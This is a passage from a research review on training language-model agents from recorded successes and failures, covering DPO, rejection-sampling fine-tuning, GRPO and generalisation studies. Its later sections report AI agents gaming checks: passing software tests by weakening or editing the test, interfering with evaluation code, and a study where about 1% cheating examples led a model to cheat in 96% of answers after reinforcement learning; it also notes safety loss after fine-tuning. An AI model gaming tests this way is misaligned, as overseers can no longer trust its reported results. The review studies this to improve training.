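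Training models to refuse unsafe requests had the same effect. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on its training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

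Pairs of whole games may also be prone to displacement. Razin and colleagues found that their similarity score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. A lost game of Taboo always uses all three guesses, while a won game may end after one. However, they tested ordinary chat data, not games.

### Good moves in lost episodes

An episode's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its moves. DPO on whole episodes therefore pushes up every move in the won episode and pushes down every move in the lost one, all with the same weight. If a software agent finds the right file, reproduces the bug and then writes a faulty patch, training discourages all three steps, which is an example of the credit assignment problem.

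This problem is smaller when both episodes open with exactly the same moves and replies, because those moves cancel in the loss. Some of the errors also average out over many pairs. For example, if agents reproduce the bug in 80% of successful episodes and 60% of failed ones, training encourages that step more often than it discourages it. But long episodes contain many moves, and researchers often have only one or two pairs per task, so a lot of noise remains.

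Pairing single turns, as in Playpen, leaves the credit problem unsolved because someone still has to know which move was better. If researchers judge the move by how the episode ended, a good second move in a game lost on the ninth becomes a rejected example. The whole update is then based on one move that may carry the wrong label.

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024), an early study of agents, compared the two kinds of pair. Its method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), begins with SFT on expert episodes. The trained agent then attempts each training task once. If it does worse than the expert on a task, the two episodes become a DPO pair in which the expert's episode is preferred. The agent can then make new attempts for another round.

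The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. RFT adds the agent's own successes to the expert episodes. The "new" tests vary the tasks; for example, an agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert episodes | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
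| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO beat RFT on all five tests, and by almost 11 points on the new ScienceWorld tasks. These results favor using failed episodes as contrasts, though they come from the number of training rounds that worked best in each environment. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores began to fall after the third round, and on ALFWorld the second and third rounds left the agent worse than SFT alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since the expert episodes and tasks stayed the same throughout.

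Training on single-step pairs worked much worse than training on whole-episode pairs. To make the single-step pairs, the researchers followed the expert's actions up to some step, let the agent choose the next one, and judged that choice by the final reward. With the same settings as whole-episode ETO, the agent's WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times smaller and a higher β raised it to 62.8, slightly below SFT. They suggest that the final reward did not measure the quality of a single action accurately enough.

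### Finding the step where a failure began

A more recent system, *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), does more to locate the mistake. It trains agents to operate a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The researchers first fine-tune the agent only on successes, after a program checks the final state of the computer and another model marks redundant steps for masking. For impossible tasks, they keep only the agent's reasoning and its final action of reporting failure, so the agent sees examples of stopping.

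Xue and colleagues use the failed episodes afterwards, to build single-step DPO pairs. For each failed episode, they find a successful one on the same or an equivalent task, then look for the first step where the agent acted differently from the successful episode although the computer was in an equivalent state. The mistake at that step becomes the rejected response. The preferred response comes from the successful episode or, if nothing there fits, from another model.

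A second pair covers the step after the mistake. The rejected response continues as if nothing had gone wrong, while the preferred response describes the unexpected screen and plans a way back. These pairs train the agent to recover from errors.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, success-only fine-tuning added 3.13 percentage points to the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter agent, and DPO added another 3.21. For a 72-billion-parameter agent, the gains were 3.69 and 3.02. The first action where a failed episode differs from a successful one isn't always a mistake, because the agent may have taken another valid route and gone wrong later. Still, comparing two actions taken in the same situation gives better evidence than the final reward alone.

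### Learning only from successes, or only from failures

In reinforcement learning, researchers can test fairly directly what successes and failures each contribute by switching off the updates from one or the other and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested training without the failures. In each round, a model made four attempts at each of 1,024 mathematics problems and trained only on the correct attempts, which is RFT repeated with fresh data. An improved version, RAFT++, also adjusts, within set limits, for how much the model has changed since it made the attempts. RAFT++ raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6 to 56.1, while GRPO, which also uses the failures, raised it to 56.3. With a small Llama model, RAFT++ scored 27.6 and GRPO scored 28.4.

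RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The model's entropy had dropped quickly, so its attempts had become more alike and it had fewer new solutions to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a token's probability could rise, which keeps entropy higher, the small Llama did better late in training. Training on failures therefore seems to help partly by preserving variety, which researchers can also do in other ways.

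Their experiments also show that training on failures can do harm. In these experiments, REINFORCE, an older method of which GRPO is a variant, gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of −1. With the small Llama, it averaged 24.2, below RAFT++. Dropping the problems where all four attempts were wrong improved its training reward more than any other single change. On such a problem, the updates make all four attempts less likely without any evidence of what would be better. GRPO skips these problems automatically.

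In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its successful attempts in some runs and only its failed attempts in others. The model made eight attempts at each MATH training problem. They then measured how often the trained model solved a problem at least once in up to 256 tries.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
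|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on failures was never rewarded for a correct answer, yet it did about as well as the others on a single try. With 256 tries, it solved at least as many problems as the untrained model, while the model trained on successes solved fewer. The differences on AIME are small in absolute terms because it has only 30 problems, but the success-trained model's drop on MATH, from 96.9 to 91.2, is harder to attribute to chance.

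Zhu and colleagues explain this by how each update shifts probability between methods. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and only A and B work. Rewarding an attempt that used A raises A's logit by 0.7 units and lowers B's by 0.2 and C's by 0.5, so B becomes less likely even though it works. Penalising an attempt that used C lowers C's logit by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.2, in proportion to how likely they already were.

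Over unlimited fresh attempts, training on successes and training on failures would have the same average effect (A up by 0.15, B up by 0.10 and C down by 0.25), because rewards for B would make up for the probability it loses when A is rewarded. With only eight attempts per problem, B may never come up, and each reward for A then makes B less likely in the next round. Training on failures doesn't lower B's probability unless an attempt using B fails for some other reason.

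This depends on the model already being likely to produce good alternatives, which not every model is. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. For a version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics, each kind of training helped on its own, but less than using both. For a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using either kind alone made it worse.

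The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess the answer without working through the problem when it was trained only on successes. Training it only on failures kept moving probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones, until it produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues also varied the relative weight of successes and failures for the mathematics model, which did best when successes were weighted half as heavily as failures.

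Learning mainly from failures makes more sense when a failed check is better evidence than a passed one. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. For this situation, Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method called NOPO, which penalises failures and never directly rewards a pass. Its penalty for each failed attempt is

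penalty = (2 / β) × log(1 + [p(attempt) / p_ref(attempt)]^β)

The penalty on a failed attempt weakens as the attempt becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed, so a problem with no passes has no effect. Both features guard against the kind of breakdown Tang and colleagues saw.

Across five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B trained with NOPO solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 48.9% after GRPO, 50.7% after the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues, and 46.9% before training. Counting success over 16 tries favors methods that keep a model's answers varied, so NOPO's advantage on a single try could well be smaller.

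### Pushing down old failures

Stored failures are riskier to use than fresh ones. Suppose researchers record a set of episodes once and then train on all of them, raising the log-probability of successes and lowering that of failures:

objective = (sum over successes of log p_new) − (sum over failures of log p_new)

The first sum has a maximum because a probability can't exceed 1, but the second has no such limit. Cutting a failure's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.0001% improves it by another 4.6. Training therefore keeps distorting the model to suppress episodes it already almost never produces. Using fresh attempts avoids this because episodes the model no longer produces drop out of the data.

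Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues introduced, gives stored failures a similar way to drop out. It trains on successes as SFT does, but gives each failure the weight

weight = min(1, p_new(episode) / p_old(episode))

If a failure is now a hundredth as likely as it was under the old model that produced it, it gets a weight of 0.01. Once a failure drops below its original probability, training in effect lowers the ratio p_new / p_old instead of its logarithm. The ratio can't go below zero, so making the failure even less likely can improve the objective only by a limited amount.

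Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, using 16 stored solutions per question. Training with the objective above worked at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions didn't state an answer in the required form. DPO remained stable but improved the model less than TOPR did. TOPR also did substantially better than the same training without the failures. Both runs used the same model, questions and successes, but removing the failures also made the dataset about a third smaller and the training shorter.

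TOPR worked best when successes made up about 10–20% of the effective weight in training, and scores fell clearly when their share exceeded 50%. In a later experiment over several rounds, the researchers kept only the first correct solution to each question and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. The model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% when they chose solutions at random. On the harder MATH problems, this helped less in the early rounds, when the model had few extra correct solutions to discard.

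### When contrast has beaten success-only training

Contrast has worked best on models that could already do the task reasonably well. Song and colleagues tested this on WebShop without any expert episodes, using a Llama model that scored 17.9 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, while training it only on pairs of its own better and worse episodes instead lowered the score to 12.5. Training on the successes first and then the pairs gave 51.2, about 3 points more than the successes alone.

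Training on successes first doesn't guarantee that contrasts will help, however. Whole-game pairs lowered the scores of models already trained on wins, both in Playpen and in the 2026 contest. Playpen's failures came from other models, whereas ETO's came from the agent itself, which may explain part of the difference. But using the model's own attempts isn't enough either. When Xiong and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly on fresh pairs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.8, compared with 56.1 under RAFT++, which used only successes.

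On a single try, the best success-only methods came within a point or two of GRPO on most of these mathematics tests. The advantage of using failures is clearer over many tries. That advantage is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but much less useful to an agent that gets one chance to edit a live system.

More success-only training may also provide some of the improvement that comes from contrasting successes with failures. Xue and colleagues' 3-point gain from DPO is measured against stopping after success-only fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on an early version of their 72-billion-parameter agent, they left out DPO and ran more rounds of success-only training. The gain over the starting model grew from 2.61 points with 20,000 training samples to 8.12 with a million. They didn't compare the two approaches at equal compute, so using the failures may simply have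 taken less compute to get a similar improvement.

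## Is the loss of generality caused by the filter or by imitation?

When Horst and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on games that other models had won, it got worse at following ordinary instructions and didn't improve, on average, at unfamiliar games. The missing failures could explain this, but the model also learned to copy other models' text, was trained on only seven games, and generalised less well the longer it trained. Any of these could make a model less general, and most studies change several of them together.

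The evidence so far suggests that the loss of generality comes more from copying unfamiliar text and training on repetitive data than from the filter. Some of this evidence comes from tests of whether a model keeps its old abilities, and some from tests of whether training on one task improves it at another. The two kinds of test sometimes give different results.

### Training under one set of rules

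*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against SFT. In one task, a model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but the test prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

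Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. The table shows the success rate for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation under the changed rules, both in per cent.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
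| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT clearly did harm in this experiment, but we can't tell which part of SFT was responsible. The SFT model copied expert answers, while the other model learned from its own attempts, including the failed ones, and got feedback on them.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the damage to the training prompts. Its experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 correct Sokoban moves, always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model then solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

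To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the game, in which the prompt asked for the new move names but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. When they replaced the move names with random words in every training example, the model solved 84–92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names. The training moves were all correct in both cases, so the filter can't explain the difference.

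Varied prompts didn't help with larger puzzles, and they hardly changed the score on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested (6% without them, 7% with them). Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised that score to 86%, and combining it with varied prompts raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained on each task, and they had discarded every response with a wrong answer. Success-only fine-tuning can therefore generalise at least as well as reinforcement learning on these tasks. However, Lin and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best checkpoint (saved copy of a model during training) for each method, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

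A fair test of whether too few task types make a model less general would keep the number and source of examples the same but spread them over more types. Lin and colleagues came close, but they varied the wording rather than the type of task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared different content by training Qwen3-14B-Base on long reasoning traces from either Countdown, an arithmetic game, or a broad collection of mathematics problems. Training on Countdown alone raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 43.8% and on GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0%. The broader collection raised them to 55.1% and 63.3%. Instruction-following on IFEval fell from 64.2% to 61.3% after Countdown but rose to 68.9% after the broader collection. Variety seems to help, but even a single toy game can teach a model something general if the transcripts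 show enough reasoning.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that SFT can generalise under suitable conditions, including long reasoning, good data and enough training.

### Copying another model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come closest to answering this section's question in *RL's Razor*. They used four methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions, varying both whose answers the model learned from and whether it also learned from failures.

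| | The model's own fresh answers | Stored answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Successes and failures | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own successes, with new attempts sampled throughout training. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much each model had forgotten on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU.

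At the same accuracy in chemistry, the two methods that used the model's own answers forgot much less than the two that used stored answers. Within each pair, learning from failures made little difference. The SFT examples came from GPT-4o and had all passed a correctness check, so SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE both discarded failures, yet only SFT caused substantial forgetting.

This is good evidence that the filter doesn't make models forget, though it comes from one task and one small model. It also leaves open whether the benefit came from using the model's own text or from constantly refreshing it, because Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test ordinary RFT, which uses a fixed set of the model's attempts.

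Shenfeld and colleagues' broader comparison of SFT and GRPO also removes some of the doubts about Playpen, where GRPO used a far smaller learning rate than SFT and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tried many settings for each method, with overlapping learning rates and no such penalty, and GRPO still caused less forgetting in the mathematics, chemistry and tool-use experiments.

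They explain this by how far training moves the model. Keeping only the model's successes gives the filtered distribution q. They prove that, of all distributions that always succeed, q has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, because it leaves the successes in their original proportions.

The model in the earlier example solves a problem with a clumsy solution 8% of the time and an elegant one 2% of the time. If it learns to match q, its divergence from the original model is 2.3. If it learns to write only the elegant solution, the divergence is −log 0.02, or 3.9. If it learns to write only a teacher's solution that it would originally have produced once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8. All three changes would make the model succeed every time on this problem, but the last would alter it far more.

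In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting quite well, accounting for 71% of the variation among language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task. These figures use the divergence measured in the opposite direction from the proof, but in the image task both directions worked almost equally well. In that task, the model had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. When they trained the model by SFT on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore needn't cause forgetting if the examples are close enough to what the model already does.

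Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether it matters which model wrote the solutions in a fixed fine-tuning dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, then fine-tuned two copies of the original model on one correct solution per problem. One copy used solutions from the GRPO-trained model, and the other used solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Both copies matched the GRPO-trained model on mathematics. On twelve other benchmarks, the copy trained on the GRPO-trained model's solutions had a higher average score than the copy trained on Qwen3-14B's, but both averaged below the GRPO-trained model.

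Part of that gap may again come from answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 19.4 after training on text from its own GRPO-trained version and 1.1 after training on text from Qwen3-14B. The second score is far below chance, like two of the scores in the Playpen study. On BBH, the model did better after training on the Qwen3-14B text, scoring 42.1 compared with 33.8 after training on the GRPO text.

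The evidence from web agents is modest. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded steps from some websites and tested it on others. Each step included an action and reasoning by another model. In half of their runs, they kept the actions but had Qwen3-8B write new reasoning to justify them, much as STaR had a model explain an answer it already knew.

| Training data (10,000 steps) | Another model's reasoning | Qwen3-8B's own reasoning |
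|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| Steps chosen for relevance and variety | 17.0 | 21.2 |

These are success rates on WebArena-Lite, where the model scored 16.4 before training. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so self-written reasoning gained about three tasks with random steps and seven with chosen ones. The websites, goals and actions were the same within each row, so this is a fairly clean test of whose reasoning works better. It suggests that most of the benefit of the data was lost when another model wrote the reasoning, but the model's score didn't fall below its starting point here.

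Larger losses appeared when Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues used 52,000 steps and cut each web page down to the part surrounding the correct action. Success fell from 18.0 to 12.7 on WebArena and from 61.1 to 40.3 on MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks. With the same 52,000 steps and uncut pages, the model scored 18.2 and 59.4, so the mismatch in reasoning style, to which they attribute falls like these, can't be the whole explanation. The cut pages may have taught the model to expect the correct button near the middle of its input, which wouldn't work on a full page.

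Li trained a 4B model on either its own successful episodes or those of other models. This model too lost less generality when trained on its own episodes, but there were fewer than half as many of them.

### Leaving out the failures

To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would train the same model on two equally large sets of attempts from the same source, one with failures and one without, and test both versions on unfamiliar tasks. *AgentTuning* came fairly close to this comparison, and the model trained on filtered transcripts scored better on tasks outside its training.

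Chu and colleagues tried to make their card-game data more varied by adding earlier wrong answers, and the checker's comments on them, to the prompts. The SFT model still got worse under the new card rule. They took this as evidence that the problem lies in SFT and not in its data. But every prompt still used the same rule for the value of the jack, queen and king, and the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that the added variety was of the wrong kind.

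Hou and colleagues got better results when they kept failures. They matched the SFT data to what GRPO had seen, first with about 39,000 correct solutions and then with about 98,000 incorrect ones added. SFT's average on the twelve other benchmarks was slightly below GRPO's with the correct solutions alone, and matched or exceeded it once the incorrect ones were added. This fits the finding that training on wrong-answer traces can work almost as well as training on correct ones. But the second dataset was about three and a half times as large, and Hou and colleagues didn't train on a random 39,000 solutions from it, so the gain may have come from the larger amount of data.

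The same problem appeared years earlier in work on games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games, which uses the same objective as SFT. Each game gives two episodes, one for each player. The table shows how often the agents beat a strong built-in opponent.

| Training episodes | Number | Win rate |
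|---|---|---|
| All | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Top players, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Top players, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| All, then wins by top players | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Dropping the top players' losses lowered performance by 14 points, but it also halved the data. In a separate test, Mathieu and colleagues found that a tenth of the episodes worked nearly as well as the full set, and that performance fell sharply with much less. The two filtered sets held about 2% and 1% of the episodes, so their small size could explain most of the damage. The researchers trained only one agent for each setting.

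The best agent was trained on games from all players, then on games from winners. The extra training probably doesn't explain its advantage, because agents of this design had stopped improving by the end of the first stage. The weaker games may have been less harmful because the agent was given the rating of the player it was imitating during training, and the researchers set this rating to the highest value at test time. The agent could therefore learn from average players without playing like them. Negative-Aware Training similarly labels failed attempts instead of discarding them.

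### Training for too long, or not long enough

Training length is the easiest of the four causes to test, because researchers can save a model at several points and compare the copies. Ren and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on other reasoning tests and was worse at following instructions. This fits the usual account of SFT damaging a model, but after eight passes the model was better than the original on all these measures.

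Repetition itself improved results. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Ren and colleagues saw clear signs of overfitting when they trained for 16 passes at twice the usual learning rate without reducing it over time. Scores then fell on most tests, including mathematics.

Other studies found the opposite. Playpen's models became less general with more training, and the Sokoban model's success with renamed moves rose briefly and then collapsed. One likely reason is that a short game move is much easier to memorise than thousands of words of reasoning. Another is that Ren and colleagues started from models without instruction training, which had less instruction-following ability to lose. Playpen's 8B Llama, for example, started with a much higher IFEval score than Qwen3-14B-Base.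 Even in Ren and colleagues' experiments, the weaker InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%.

Longer training also didn't prevent a loss of safety. After learning from correct mathematics solutions, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes reasoning that an answer would be "for educational purposes". The loss was much smaller when Ren and colleagues trained on only the final written solutions, without the long reasoning. A filter that checks the answer to a mathematics problem couldn't have detected the loss of safety.

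### Losing variety

A model can keep its old abilities and still become narrower in how it solves the tasks it trains on. An ideal round of filtering doesn't cause this, but with only a few successes per task, chance changes the proportions of different solutions every round.

Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, so two of its solutions use different methods half the time. Each round keeps four solutions, and the model learns to use the methods in exactly the proportions found in those four. On average, the chance that two solutions use different methods falls by a quarter per round, to 38% after one round and 12% after five. If each round kept 40 solutions, the chance would still be 44% after five rounds. A real model would probably narrow more slowly, since it also learns methods from other problems.

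The success-only reinforcement learning experiments by Zhu, Xia and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues show a loss of this kind, both in the number of problems solved over many tries and in entropy. Both groups trained on the model's own fresh attempts, so using a model's own text seems to protect its old abilities but not the variety of its answers.

Training on another model's text may instead widen the range of methods a student uses, because that text can contain methods the student rarely tries. For example, the smallest student that Yu and colleagues trained solved more problems within 16 tries after one round of SFT on a teacher's correct traces. None of these studies tracks how many different methods survive several rounds of ordinary RFT.

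Hou and colleagues counted methods, but they compared datasets of different sizes rather than repeated rounds. They had a language model label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Datasets with eight solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods than datasets with one, and models trained on the larger datasets used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. The difference in coverage is partly due to dataset size alone, because a method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A method that appeared 20 times in the smallest dataset would be expected to appear about 160 times in one eight times as large, even if it made up the same share of solutions.

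### Mixing in other data

Mixing in general examples, such as ordinary questions and instructions, might keep the model from losing its earlier abilities. A good test would add different amounts of this general data to the same set of successful episodes, then measure performance on both the trained task and the earlier abilities. None of the experiments described here does this.

The nearest result, from Playpen, isn't very encouraging. Mixing formatting exercises into the won games recovered more than half of what the 8B model had lost on MMLU-Pro but less than a sixth of what it had lost on IFEval, and it didn't help the 70B model on MMLU-Pro. These exercises were much narrower than general data, so a broader mixture could work better.

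Hou and colleagues instead mixed mathematics solutions from two sources. With one solution per problem, the mixture with the best average on other benchmarks was 70% text from the GRPO-trained version and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With the larger datasets, the best mixture was 90% text from the GRPO-trained version and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and its average was higher than GRPO's. The exact proportions look unreliable, because the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, went from 47.8 to 28.2 to 52.9 as the share from Qwen3-14B rose from 30% to 50% to 70%.

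Lin and colleagues tried adding a penalty during SFT to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty helped with renamed moves and changed card values, but less than varying the prompts did, and it sometimes lowered scores on the original task. For a benchmark with fixed instructions, rewording them in the training transcripts is probably the easiest thing to try first.

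## What if the recorded success was lucky or dishonest?

An outcome filter keeps every episode that ends in success, however the model achieved it. In many of Playpen's won games, one player gave a copied, useless description and the other guessed correctly anyway. In a random environment, a bad gamble sometimes succeeds. A software agent can produce a passing patch by luck, or it can cheat, for example by weakening the test.

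There is little direct evidence on how much harm lucky successes do as training data. The evidence on cheating is stronger and more worrying. In one experiment, cheats made up about 1% of the training examples and had almost no visible effect after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the model cheated in nearly every attempt.

### Passing by luck

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 passing attempts at 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, made by eight models using the same agent software. They classed 122 (10.7%) as "lucky", meaning that the agent had succeeded by a poor route.

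Their program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It merges several passing attempts at a task into a branching map of routes that worked, then scores each attempt from 0 to 100 against a map built from other attempts. An attempt earns up to 25 points for how much of the closest known route it covers, and up to 25 for moving from exploring to editing to checking without backtracking or blindly repeating failed actions. It earns up to 40 more on other measures of how well its actions and stages match the map, and 10 for passing the tests. A passing attempt that scores below 47 counts as lucky.

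The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. In a pilot set, a threshold of about 46 best separated passing attempts from failing ones, but Sahoo and colleagues calculated it for a related score and then applied it to this one. A lucky pass is therefore, roughly, an attempt that passed although its steps looked like those of a failure. They found five kinds:

| Kind of lucky pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated tries until one worked | 42 |
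| Partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| Short fix with no checking | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Only the partial fixes are clearly wrong, and they make up 3.6% of passing attempts. The 15 valid approaches arguably shouldn't count as lucky. The rest probably did fix the bug, so a model trained on them would learn wasteful or careless habits more than false solutions. Some of the attempts that succeeded after many tries may be useful, because they show an agent continuing after an error.

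The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A newer model isn't always a safer source of training episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 18.7% and produced an unusually large number of short, unchecked fixes.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their scores to filter training data but leave training experiments to future work. The closest evidence is from *ClawTrack*, where attempts chosen for how the agent worked made better training data than randomly chosen successes. However, that experiment selected the best attempts, which may help much more than dropping the worst tenth. Dropping lucky passes could also remove some variety from the training data, because ten of the 47 tasks supplied 63% of those passes.

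### Passing by cheating

Cheating doesn't always help an agent pass. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) counted suspicious behaviour in one of its own models' attempts at software tasks. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall, but only 41.5% of the time when it interfered with the evaluation software. Keeping only the passing attempts would therefore reduce the share with such interference from 8.3% to about 5.7%. The model passed 72.3% of the time when it retrieved an existing solution, so the same filter would raise the share of those attempts from 4.3% to about 5.2%.

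These are only associations, and the model may have interfered more often on tasks it couldn't solve. But they suggest that filtering by outcome leaves most of the cheating in the data and slightly favours the kind that works best.

Cheats make up a larger share of the recorded successes on hard tasks. Suppose a teacher cheats successfully in 2% of its attempts at every task. Cheats will then be about one in 46 of the kept successes on a task it solves honestly 90% of the time, and half of them on a task it solves honestly only 2% of the time. Sampling a hard task repeatedly until it yields enough successes, which helped in mathematics, could therefore fill the training set with cheats if the check is easy to pass dishonestly.

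### From 1% of the data to 96% of the answers

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) turned the arithmetic game Countdown into a task that let them measure cheating exactly. The model receives a problem file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. It can find a correct expression, or alter the problem or the test so that a wrong answer passes. A separate check, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

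The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Nobody told it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating.

They fine-tuned several student models on the kept attempts for five passes, then trained them with GRPO on new problems. The reward depended on passing the test and using the right format. They also ran GRPO on the same models without fine-tuning them first. The table shows how often five of the models cheated.

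| Student | GRPO alone | After SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | Near 0 | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | Near 0 | 80–90% at its peak |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | Near 0 | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Near 0 | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat through GRPO alone, without being fine-tuned on cheats, and one of them cheated in about 60% of its answers. Fine-tuning on cheats also doesn't always lead to cheating, as with Llama-3.1-8B.

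For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further run shows that the cheats were responsible, rather than SFT in general. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat, about 1% of the examples, from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model's honest success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any version they tried.

After SFT, the model had learned to cheat but still cheated at a near-zero rate. A team that tested it at that point would have seen nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the few cheats it produced. The risk may be much smaller for a project that stops after success-only fine-tuning, but many pipelines, including Marathoner's, use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

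The examples also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by changing the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through GRPO alone, changed the problem.

### The share of cheats

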